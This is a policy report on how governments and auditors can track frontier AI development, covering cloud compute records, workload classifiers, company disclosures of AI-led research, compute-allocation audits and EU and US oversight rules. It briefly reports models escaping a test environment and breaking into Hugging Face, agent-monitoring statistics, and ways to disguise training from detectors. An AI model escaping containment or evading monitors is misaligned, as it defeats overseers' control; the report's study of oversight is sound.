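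The result depends on the assumed utilisation. If the customer achieved 60%, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP after 4.7 million chip-hours, before the second warning. If it trained at 40% utilisation but with 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's peak speed, it would reach the threshold just as the first warning arrived. A cautious provider could set its warnings by assuming that chips run at full speed, though this would cause more false alarms. It could also measure how busy the chips are. *Governing Through the Cloud* calls this an empirical estimate, as opposed to a theoretical one based on the hours billed.

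Chip-hours also include work that never goes into the final model. Egan and Heim write that a developer's total use may be two to four times the compute of the training run. A customer whose rentals add up to 10²⁵ FLOP may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 to 5 × 10²⁴. A warning based on rentals would then come early, which is the safer error if it only triggers an identity check.

Cloud providers will often know about a large run before it starts. Chips are scarce, so a customer that wants thousands of them usually has to negotiate with the sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or clearly above it from the outset.

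Their scheme concerns training, but the same records also count the chips that run finished models. Goemans and colleagues list cloud governance as one way to address capabilities that developers and users add after training. However, a provider can't tell from a large number of chip-hours whether a customer used them for one model that reasons at length or for millions of short replies.

### Telling training from other work

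Providers could learn more if they could recognise training from the outside, a task known as workload classification. During training, chips process separate batches of data and then share their results, so power use and network traffic rise and fall across the whole cluster, typically about once a second. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, power use across the data centre jumped by tens of megawatts at a time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips answering users' requests do not need to share results between batches in this way.

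Network traffic has recognisable patterns too. *Collective Communication Profiling of Modern-day Machine Learning Workloads* (2025) found that chips communicated in similar ways when training different language models, and in different ways when training vision models. *NIXT* (2026) describes a tool that monitors this traffic and found a few regular patterns in pre-training on up to 2,048 H100s. The tool is meant to find slow chips and network faults, but it runs in production clusters, so some operators may already have the data needed to recognise these patterns.

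The best-known result in this field is an accuracy of 95% on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research cluster. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, released records of 3,430 jobs that they had run and labelled themselves. The jobs covered ten families of neural network, divided into 26 classes. About 86% trained vision models, 11% trained language models, and the rest trained graph neural networks. Their best classifier used one minute of readings from each chip and identified the right class 93% of the time.

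Weiss, McDonald and colleagues raised this to just over 95% in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022). They used seven readings, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They divided each recording into windows and calculated the average or the variation within each one, so the classifier could use data from the whole job.

Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this figure as accuracy in identifying AI training, but every labelled job was a training job. The classifier was trained to distinguish kinds of model, and the data cannot show whether it would misclassify a weather simulation or a busy chatbot as training. The test may also have been too easy. Weiss and colleagues randomly split 19,481 recordings, one per chip, into training and test sets, so recordings from the same job could appear in both.

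There are other reasons to doubt that the result applies to today's clusters. The Supercloud had 448 Nvidia V100 chips, several generations older than those in current data centres. The largest language model in the data was BERT, whose larger version has 340 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers ran the jobs with standard software, whereas a commercial provider's customers use many different kinds.

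Three studies from 2026 come closer to what a regulator would need. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw and memory use, taken once a second. The workloads they tested included inference (running a finished model), scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining, so their classifier had to separate training from other work. A classifier built on readings from one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90% accurate on another type.

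Software reads these counters, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. This matters less when a provider monitors a tenant than when a regulator monitors the provider. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided relying on the counters by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200. The clearest sign of training was the optimiser update, the step that changes the model's parameters, because it has a distinctive power draw and never occurs when a finished model answers requests.

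A regulator is unlikely to attach a probe to every chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter for a whole facility would be enough to detect training. The method looks for the roughly once-a-second rhythm of training and follows it as it drifts, for example when a slow chip holds up the rest. It needs only two meter readings a second. However, the power data were simulated, and the researchers chose many of the settings for the simulated inference themselves.

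| Study | Signal | What it covered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weiss and colleagues | Seven chip readings | 3,430 training jobs on V100s | Over 95% accuracy in naming the kind of model |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine chip readings | 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia chip models, at most eight chips at once | 98.2% accuracy in recognising training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one chip's power cable | 930 five-second recordings, with 17 AI models and 25 other tasks | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work |
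| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole facility | Simulated five-minute recordings | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms |

In all three 2026 studies, deliberate disguise could make training harder to detect, though it often slowed the operator's work or required extra compute. False alarms are a serious problem even without disguise. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of jobs that weren't training. If 10 jobs out of 1,000 were training runs, it would probably find all 10 but also flag about 30 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, as in the study by Kimpson and colleagues, would mean almost three false alarms per facility per day unless the observer combined evidence from many windows. Their meter would also react to any other machinery with a similar cycle.

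*Governing Through the Cloud* suggests a way to use classifiers that makes their errors less serious. The provider would first select the few customers with enough chips to train a leading model and ask them what they planned to do. It would then compare each answer with the classifier's result, and follow up if the two disagreed or the result was uncertain. A classifier with a 3% error rate could be quite helpful in this process, but it would be much too unreliable as the sole basis for reporting a customer to the government.

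### American rules and bills

Executive Order 14110 gave compute providers two main duties. Under one of them, any company had to report the existence and location of a cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and had fast enough internal connections. Reaching that speed in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 100,000 H100s. A third as many could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 90 days at 40% utilisation, so the rule would have missed some clusters that could train a model above the order's threshold.

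The other duty was to report foreign customers who trained such models. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of every foreign customer. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already criticised this broad approach as ineffective against cyberattacks and bad for privacy and competitiveness. The proposal left out American customers, whom Egan and Heim's scheme would have covered.

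The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposed identity checks were also based on an order Trump issued in 2021, during his first term, which required the department to make cloud providers verify their customers to combat cyberattacks. Revoking Biden's order did not cancel the earlier one. As of April 2026, according to Ansari, neither the United States nor the EU had an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

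Lawmakers have also tried to close a gap in export controls. The 2022 and 2023 controls stopped American companies from selling advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips over the internet. A July 2023 House bill would have banned this remote use by anyone in China or Macau. The House passed a different measure, the Remote Access Security Act, in September 2024 and a new version in January 2026. The act would let the Commerce Department apply export controls to remote access.

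Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban. A company cannot get back a chip it has exported, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute a remote customer uses and cut off access at any time. They would require a licence only for customers on the US government's restricted list who want compute above the threshold. This seems the better approach as long as providers know who their customers are, which the identity checks were supposed to ensure.

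### Tracking where chips are

Chip makers know who bought their chips but may lose track of them after a resale. Export controls rely on officials being able to detect chips passing through third countries, but Ansari points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to do this. Under one proposal, companies would report every sale and transfer of advanced chips to a registry. A registry depends on honest reports, so other proposals would have the chip itself help confirm its location.

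In one such design, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce, and the server measures the delay. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never closer. This can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but often not which side of a border it is on.

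The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require a location check on advanced chips before export. In December 2025 Nvidia described optional monitoring software for data-centre operators that could also help locate chips. Such software is of little use against smuggling, because smugglers can decline to install it.

Rahman and Tajdari argue that a regulator needs to know what a chip is doing as well as where it is. A chip can stay in an approved data centre in Malaysia while a customer in another country trains a model on it. Location checks therefore help most against smuggling, and officials still need the provider's records to find out who uses the chips. Counters inside the chip that securely measure training compute will take longer to arrive than location checks. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and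 another four years to reach enough chips.

### Objections and replies

Privacy is a weak objection to counting chip-hours, because providers already do it. The identity checks are more intrusive because they require the home addresses of company owners. Sending such data abroad can also be unlawful, and the EU's highest court has struck down two agreements on transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and his co-authors suggest that providers report a foreign customer to the customer's own government, if it is an ally, and share details only when they have reason to suspect a violation. That would answer much of the privacy objection for a few dozen large developers, but it would not justify checking every foreign customer, which the Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

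Customers who dislike the checks could move to foreign providers. Egan and Heim reply that American companies dominate the cloud market and that the United States could refuse to export chips to countries without similar rules. They would prefer an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The threat to withhold chips is weaker where providers have alternatives, as Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows. Strict American rules could also encourage other countries to develop their own chips and cloud services, which would leave American officials with less information than before.

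When a developer spreads training over several sites or providers, no single provider can see all of it. Rahman and Tajdari cite research arguing that providers could still detect such training if each can recognise training on its own chips.

Developers that own their data centres, such as SpaceX, are the hardest to track because no outside provider keeps records on them. Egan and Heim would extend the duties to companies that use their own chips, which would keep the same records about themselves. Heim and his co-authors recognise that a company has little reason to report itself, and that a provider with a large stake in a developer has a similar conflict of interest. They recommend spot checks, protection for whistleblowers and, in the longer term, rules to keep providers independent of their customers.

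These measures would make it riskier to keep false records, but officials would still depend on the company's own figures. A power meter outside the company's control could provide an independent check, and work by Kimpson and colleagues suggests that a fairly simple one might be enough. The next step would be to test such a meter at a real data centre, where the operator can tell the researchers whether they correctly guessed which jobs were running.

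## Company accounts of models used in-house

Chip-hours and power readings can show that a company is running a lot of work on its own machines, but only the company knows what that work is and which models it uses. Outsiders know least about a developer's strongest models before release, when they cannot use or test them and many legal duties have not yet begun.

In-house use matters more now because companies use these models to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) points out that public benchmarks measure what a model can do but not how much it speeds up AI development. Outsiders need evidence from inside the companies to assess that speedup.

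### Legal duties before release

In their January 2026 analysis of EU and American rules, Kwon and Casper found that it was often unclear whether a duty applied to in-house use. Where a duty did apply, companies assessed their models at fixed points, although in-house models change continually. Regulators also had no independent way to find out which models a company was running.

California's SB 53 shows all of these problems. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it releases the model. Large developers have some duties before then. Their safety frameworks must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from in-house use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must review these assessments when deciding to use a model extensively in-house, and send the state a confidential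 summary every quarter. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, and say whether in-house use was involved. Employees who work on such risks can raise concerns anonymously. New York's RAISE Act imposes nearly the same duties, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and doesn't protect whistleblowers.

Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither can independently check them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains daily through February. By March the model may be far more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it had nothing to disclose before the next quarterly summary.

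The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models probably extend to much in-house use. The rules apply to models that a company places on the market. Under a recital in the Act, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying the system for the company's "own use". Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act covers most models that developers use for real work in-house, though this reading is untested.

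Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before release. They must evaluate a model again after a large enough change in its training compute, its inference compute or the tools it can use. They must also report serious incidents involving models they never release. However, the detailed report on a model is due when the model goes on the market, and for in-house models the main document is the company's general safety framework. The developer also decides whether a change is big enough to undermine its earlier safety case, so a series of small changes may never trigger a review.

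### How Anthropic counts research led by Claude

Companies have begun to publish more than these laws require. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It also covers the oversight of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) and how compute is divided.

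IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much of the work AI did. Separate Claude raters then assigned levels on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work measured, but was not fully autonomous in any of it.

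Claude models both gathered the evidence and rated it, so a tendency to overrate Claude's contribution could affect the result twice. A constant bias would not easily explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. Part of the rise might come from counting a task only once Claude leads it. If Claude was close to leading many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have made them all count.

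The oversight figures are also hard to interpret because they don't measure how much misconduct the monitors miss. Anthropic examined more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that its real-time monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system checks finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a human reviewer.

### How OpenAI measures its agents' success

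OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) explained that an AI classifier looks for evidence of whether an agent succeeded, and that OpenAI groups the tasks by how long a person would need for them. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that in October agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, up from 23% in March.

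The average hides large differences between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed at about three-quarters of complex tasks that involved writing inference code.

In September, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. If the November figure also leaves them out, the true success rate could be quite different. For example, if 30 out of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded at 46% of the other 70, there would be about 32 known successes. The true rate could then be anywhere from about 32% to 62%, depending on how many of the 30 uncertain tasks succeeded.

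A company's reported success rate also depends on whether it counts tasks in which people intervened. In the six months before the September post, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, so counting only unaided work would give a much lower rate.

OpenAI also publishes figures on how much its staff use agents. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by the November post this had risen to $2,400. These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends all night on a failed experiment still adds to them. OpenAI warns that as agents take over more work, the tasks they cannot do will increasingly limit the pace of research.

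### Why the figures cannot be compared

It would be a mistake to conclude from these percentages that OpenAI has automated more of its research than Anthropic.

| | Anthropic's 26% | OpenAI's 46% |
|---|---|---|
| Month in 2026 | August | October |
| Work covered | AI research and development across the company | Two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave to agents |
| What counts | Claude leads the work and people supervise | The agent completes the task without help |
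| Who judges | Claude raters | OpenAI's AI classifier |

A success rate also depends on which tasks people delegate. One company might give agents 20% of its research tasks, of which they complete 90%, while another gives them 80%, of which they complete 40%. The first has the higher success rate, but its agents complete only 18% of all tasks, compared with 32% at the second. Within one company, researchers may delegate harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the improvement in the success rate.

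It is even harder to work out how much any of this speeds up AI progress. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that its Mythos model had raised productivity about fourfold, and that doubling overall progress would require a gain roughly ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes the second estimate and guesses that making researchers work about five times faster would be enough to double progress.

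METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. However, the size of the acceleration remains uncertain. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models.

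OpenAI and Anthropic now both publish their pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures in November, and Anthropic responded with its own on 4 December, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss is a more objective measure than a rating of who led a task, though two companies' figures are directly comparable only if they test their models on the same text. Loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning and does not show what a company uses the model for.

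### Proposals for mandatory disclosure

As long as disclosure is voluntary, each company can choose its own measures and stop publishing them when the results become unfavorable. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed requiring developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that the framework would give the federal government a closer look at AI's role in building models. The group published the proposal while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

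OpenAI supports a similar duty. It wrote in September that the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards AI that can improve itself. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests that such reports include how much of its research a company has automated, how it manages the risks and what incidents have occurred.

A legal duty to report these figures would make them comparable only if it also specified what to count. If companies only had to state how much of their research AI performs, Anthropic could say 26% and OpenAI 46%, and both would have complied. Regulators would have to define which tasks to include, what counts as success and how to treat uncertain cases, and revise these rules as the work changed. Compute might be easier to standardise, because every company already measures it in chip-hours.

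### An account of all compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly publish how they divide their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. They want to slow AI development by moving compute away from research that makes models more capable, and a company that promised to do this would need a way to prove it. The figures would also be useful to a government that had no plan to slow AI development.

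The company logs every job on its chips, including the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets. When a model answers requests, the company records which model it is and the number of tokens. It also keeps the text, unless the customer has a zero-data-retention contract, which bars the provider from storing it. Entries are linked so that an auditor can trace who or what started a job. For example, if an employee asks an agent to improve a model and the agent starts a training run, the run's entry links back to the agent.

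Next, the company converts hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job using both AI and human review. "Capabilities" work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes training, experiments with algorithms, preparing data and in-house use of models for any of these. The company also estimates how much of its compute was idle, for example because of breakdowns or spare machines.

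The company then publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give this invented example:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output later helps train models | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities work accounts for 66% of the total, including the 2% that feeds into training. In a second example, where the company has slowed down, capabilities work falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%. The report would also explain the method, list unresolved discrepancies, estimate the error rate and describe a random sample of projects that the company classified as non-capabilities work. Dean and Larsen would first include the report in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move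 it to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

Finally, an outside auditor verifies the account. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides this into two tasks. The auditor must confirm that the compute it can see matches the published shares, and that the company has no undeclared compute. Billing records from compute providers and satellite estimates of the company's data centres could help with the second task.

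Data from OpenAI show why the account has to cover all compute. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but use by other models rose enough to offset about 85% of the drop. Someone who tracked only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though the total hardly changed. The data also suggest that OpenAI already keeps some of the records the scheme needs.

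### What a sample of 30 projects can reveal

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing descriptions of, for example, 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random with a probability proportional to their compute. If 5% of the compute in this category belongs to mislabelled projects, each draw has a 95% chance of missing them. The chance that at least one appears among 30 independent draws is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79,

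or 79%. With a fresh sample in the next report, the chance of drawing at least one over the two reports would be about 95%. If only 1% of the compute were mislabelled, a single sample would include a case just 26% of the time.

In the example above, other research and development uses 4% of the company's compute, so 5% of that category is 0.2% of the total. Hiding a large programme there would be very risky. If the company disguised enough capabilities work to double the category from 4% to 8%, half the category's compute would be mislabelled, and 30 draws would almost certainly include some of that work.

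Readers may not recognise a mislabelled project in the sample, because the company writes the descriptions. If they could spot only half of the mislabelled projects, the 79% would fall to 53%. An auditor with access to the code would recognise more of them. The sample also does not cover capabilities work that a company has recorded as serving customers or as idle time, so the auditor would have to look for that work in other ways.

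### Defining capabilities research

The scheme depends on a distinction between safety work and capabilities work that its inventors admit they cannot define precisely. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful to customers. A better tool for finding faults in a training run helps safety researchers and everyone else. Under Dean and Larsen's broad definition, both the training and the tool would probably count as capabilities work.

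Dean and Larsen argue that the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot use the other category to make its models much more capable. This is a reasonable rule for catching evasion, and a broad definition leaves companies less room to argue about labels. But if governments or companies also cap capabilities work, a broad definition would make safety research with useful side effects compete with ordinary training for the same limited compute. For an account that only informs the public, adding a third category for mixed work would be more accurate than forcing every project into one of two.

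The shares of compute could also mislead readers about a company's priorities. Anthropic notes that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, so a small share doesn't necessarily mean little effort. Publishing the number of staff in each category would help. Larsen and Dean (2026), who presented the scheme on the AI Futures Project's blog, wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had published quickly because they considered the problem urgent.

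### Trade secrets

Companies disclose less by reporting percentages than by reporting absolute amounts, but outsiders can often convert percentages into amounts. Suppose a company has the equivalent of a million H100s, which Epoch AI might be able to estimate from satellite images. If the company reports that 64% of its compute went to capabilities work over two weeks, that is about 215 million chip-hours, or roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers. This would be very useful to a regulator, and to a competitor trying to work out how much the company was spending on its next model.

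Publishing a description of a research project could give away more than publishing its share of compute would. To limit this risk, Dean and Larsen would publish descriptions only of non-capabilities projects, which are less likely to contain commercially valuable ideas, though the auditor would still need to see the descriptions of the other projects.

Anthropic gave METR access for an independent assessment but controlled what was published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing a faster way to do research could defeat the purpose of monitoring, but the redactions mean that readers largely have to take METR's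 conclusion on trust.

Access was still useful because METR reached its own conclusions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. The same arrangement would suit compute accounts. The company could publish the shares and show the job records only to the auditor, who would tell the public what the company had withheld and whether it affected the result.

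## Audits, inspections and technical checks

A developer's report can be false, or it can be accurate but omit an entire training run. Catching a false statement requires examining the evidence behind it. Omissions are harder to catch because the checker must find signs of something the developer never mentioned. METR's reviews of Anthropic and the compute accounts that Dean and Larsen propose both depend on a company agreeing to open its records. Some governments can now demand evidence, and researchers are working on ways to check a training run without relying on the developer's claims.

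### "Trust but verify" in California

The "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* in November 2026 to help officials apply SB 53 and similar laws. *Trust but Verify* explains that lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act early, but may leave society exposed to serious risks if they wait. A disclosure law gives them evidence for later decisions.

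The Carnegie team advises California to take particular care over choices that will shape the system for years: which companies to cover, how detailed their safety frameworks must be, and how to sort incident reports by urgency. Detailed frameworks are much easier to verify. If a framework promises a specific hacking test before staff may use a new model, an auditor can ask for the results and their dates, but there is no clear way to check a promise to take "appropriate measures". The team also wants California to expand its pool of evaluators, make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

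California legislators have twice come close to requiring outside checks. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, included annual third-party audits, according to the law firm ZwillGen. SB 53 lost its requirement for outside evaluators before the final vote. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warned that without such checks the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. This seems right, because officials can easily see when a company has not published a framework, but would have more trouble telling whether it has misreported an internal test.

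### The EU's first requests

The EU's AI Office gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also have a model taken off the EU market. The powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, and the Office can fine a company just for refusing to answer a request, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

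The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions about their duties to test models and reduce risks. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

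The European Commission asked AI developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, how they comply with copyright rules.

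Virkkunen did not name the companies. The Commission had not sent requests to every developer, because it had already been talking closely with some of them. A company that received no request may therefore have been more forthcoming than one that did, and outsiders cannot tell which companies have answered. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another and then impose a fine.

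In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

All these requests produce more statements from the companies. These statements are more useful than voluntary disclosures because officials choose the questions, but officials still need a way to check the answers. Several civil society groups, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, argued in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They said the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute and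 test results.

That would take more staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people in late July. By late September, the AI Office had about 40 people working on AI safety, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Even if all 40 did nothing but evaluations, they could cover only ten developers with four evaluators each.

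The Office's powers are also least certain before a model's release. When OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it was unclear whether the Act applied, because it generally exempts testing before release. Kwon and Casper read the Act more broadly, as covering most models that developers use for real work in-house, but that reading would not necessarily cover a model still being tested.

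### Outside auditors in the United States

American rules rely more on private auditors. The nearest deadline comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they know what standard to apply.

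Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). That is slow for this industry, since a company could release and replace a model between audits. Auditors could partly make up for this by examining how the company decides when to retest a model and checking a sample of those decisions from the whole year.

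California is preparing rules for AI evaluators. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and the other creates a register of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether evaluators should work inside the companies developing the most powerful systems, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

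California's proposed Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). An auditor who works there all year could fill the gap Kwon and Casper identified in the quarterly summaries by noticing when a model changes between formal assessments.

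### Independence, secrecy and skilled staff

Johnson describes evaluators as auditing AI systems on behalf of the companies that create them. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its income, or for access to the next model, has a reason to be lenient. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators. To reduce the incentive for leniency, the state could choose an auditor from the register and bill the developer. The developer could then no longer shop around for a lenient auditor, though the auditor might still hope for other work from the company.

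The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* says outside assessors are likely to have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own reviewers and to bring a wider range of expertise. It also warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously difficult to build. The center's companion article, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, adds that a badly designed system could protect companies more than people. For example, a developer that had passed a narrow audit could cite it as proof of good practice after an accident the audit was not designed to prevent.

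This risk is smaller when an audit covers facts rather than safety as a whole. An accountant can check whether chip-hours match electricity bills, or whether a company ran a test on the date it reported. Deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon takes rarer skills and leaves more room for disagreement. Governments short of specialists could start with the factual checks, which they also need for tracking models.

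Governments, AI developers and auditors all want people with the rarer skills. *Trust but Verify* had 13 authors. One has since joined the California office that receives developers' reports, and another has joined Anthropic. A member of the paper's advisory group now works at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean an auditor may be examining a future employer. Waiting periods before auditors can join a company they have examined would reduce this conflict of interest but would also make the job less attractive.

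Developers object mainly that an auditor who sees training code, data and parameters could leak a model worth billions of dollars, and that each additional copy gives thieves another target. Auditors can work on the developer's premises and publish only their conclusions, but then the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. Letting auditors disclose that a company has redacted evidence, as METR could under its arrangement with Anthropic, is a sensible minimum. Governments could go further and let auditors send the full evidence to a regulator in confidence.

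### What whistleblowers add

Employees can report things that an auditor would not know to ask about, such as an undeclared training run or a test result the company left out of its report. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI developers. Two other channels opened alongside it, one for any person or company to complain about a suspected violation within the Office's remit, and one for downstream developers to report a model's developer for poor documentation or other failures. Downstream developers may well notice when a model behaves differently from its documentation.

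In the United States, California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers. Under July 2025 amendments, the state's attorney general would also publish an annual anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for routine checks. Few employees see a company's whole research programme, and those with valuable shares in it have a financial reason to keep quiet. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a company is following the rules. A tip is most useful when officials can follow it up quickly, for example by asking for the records of one cluster in a particular week. The EU can do this because it has the power to demand documents.

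### A proposed international monitor

A national regulator has limited power over a developer that does no business in its territory. Finland and Norway have led an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. Uuk reports that twenty other countries have signed it and the EU has backed it. Canada has separately proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter to EU leaders asks them to support it.

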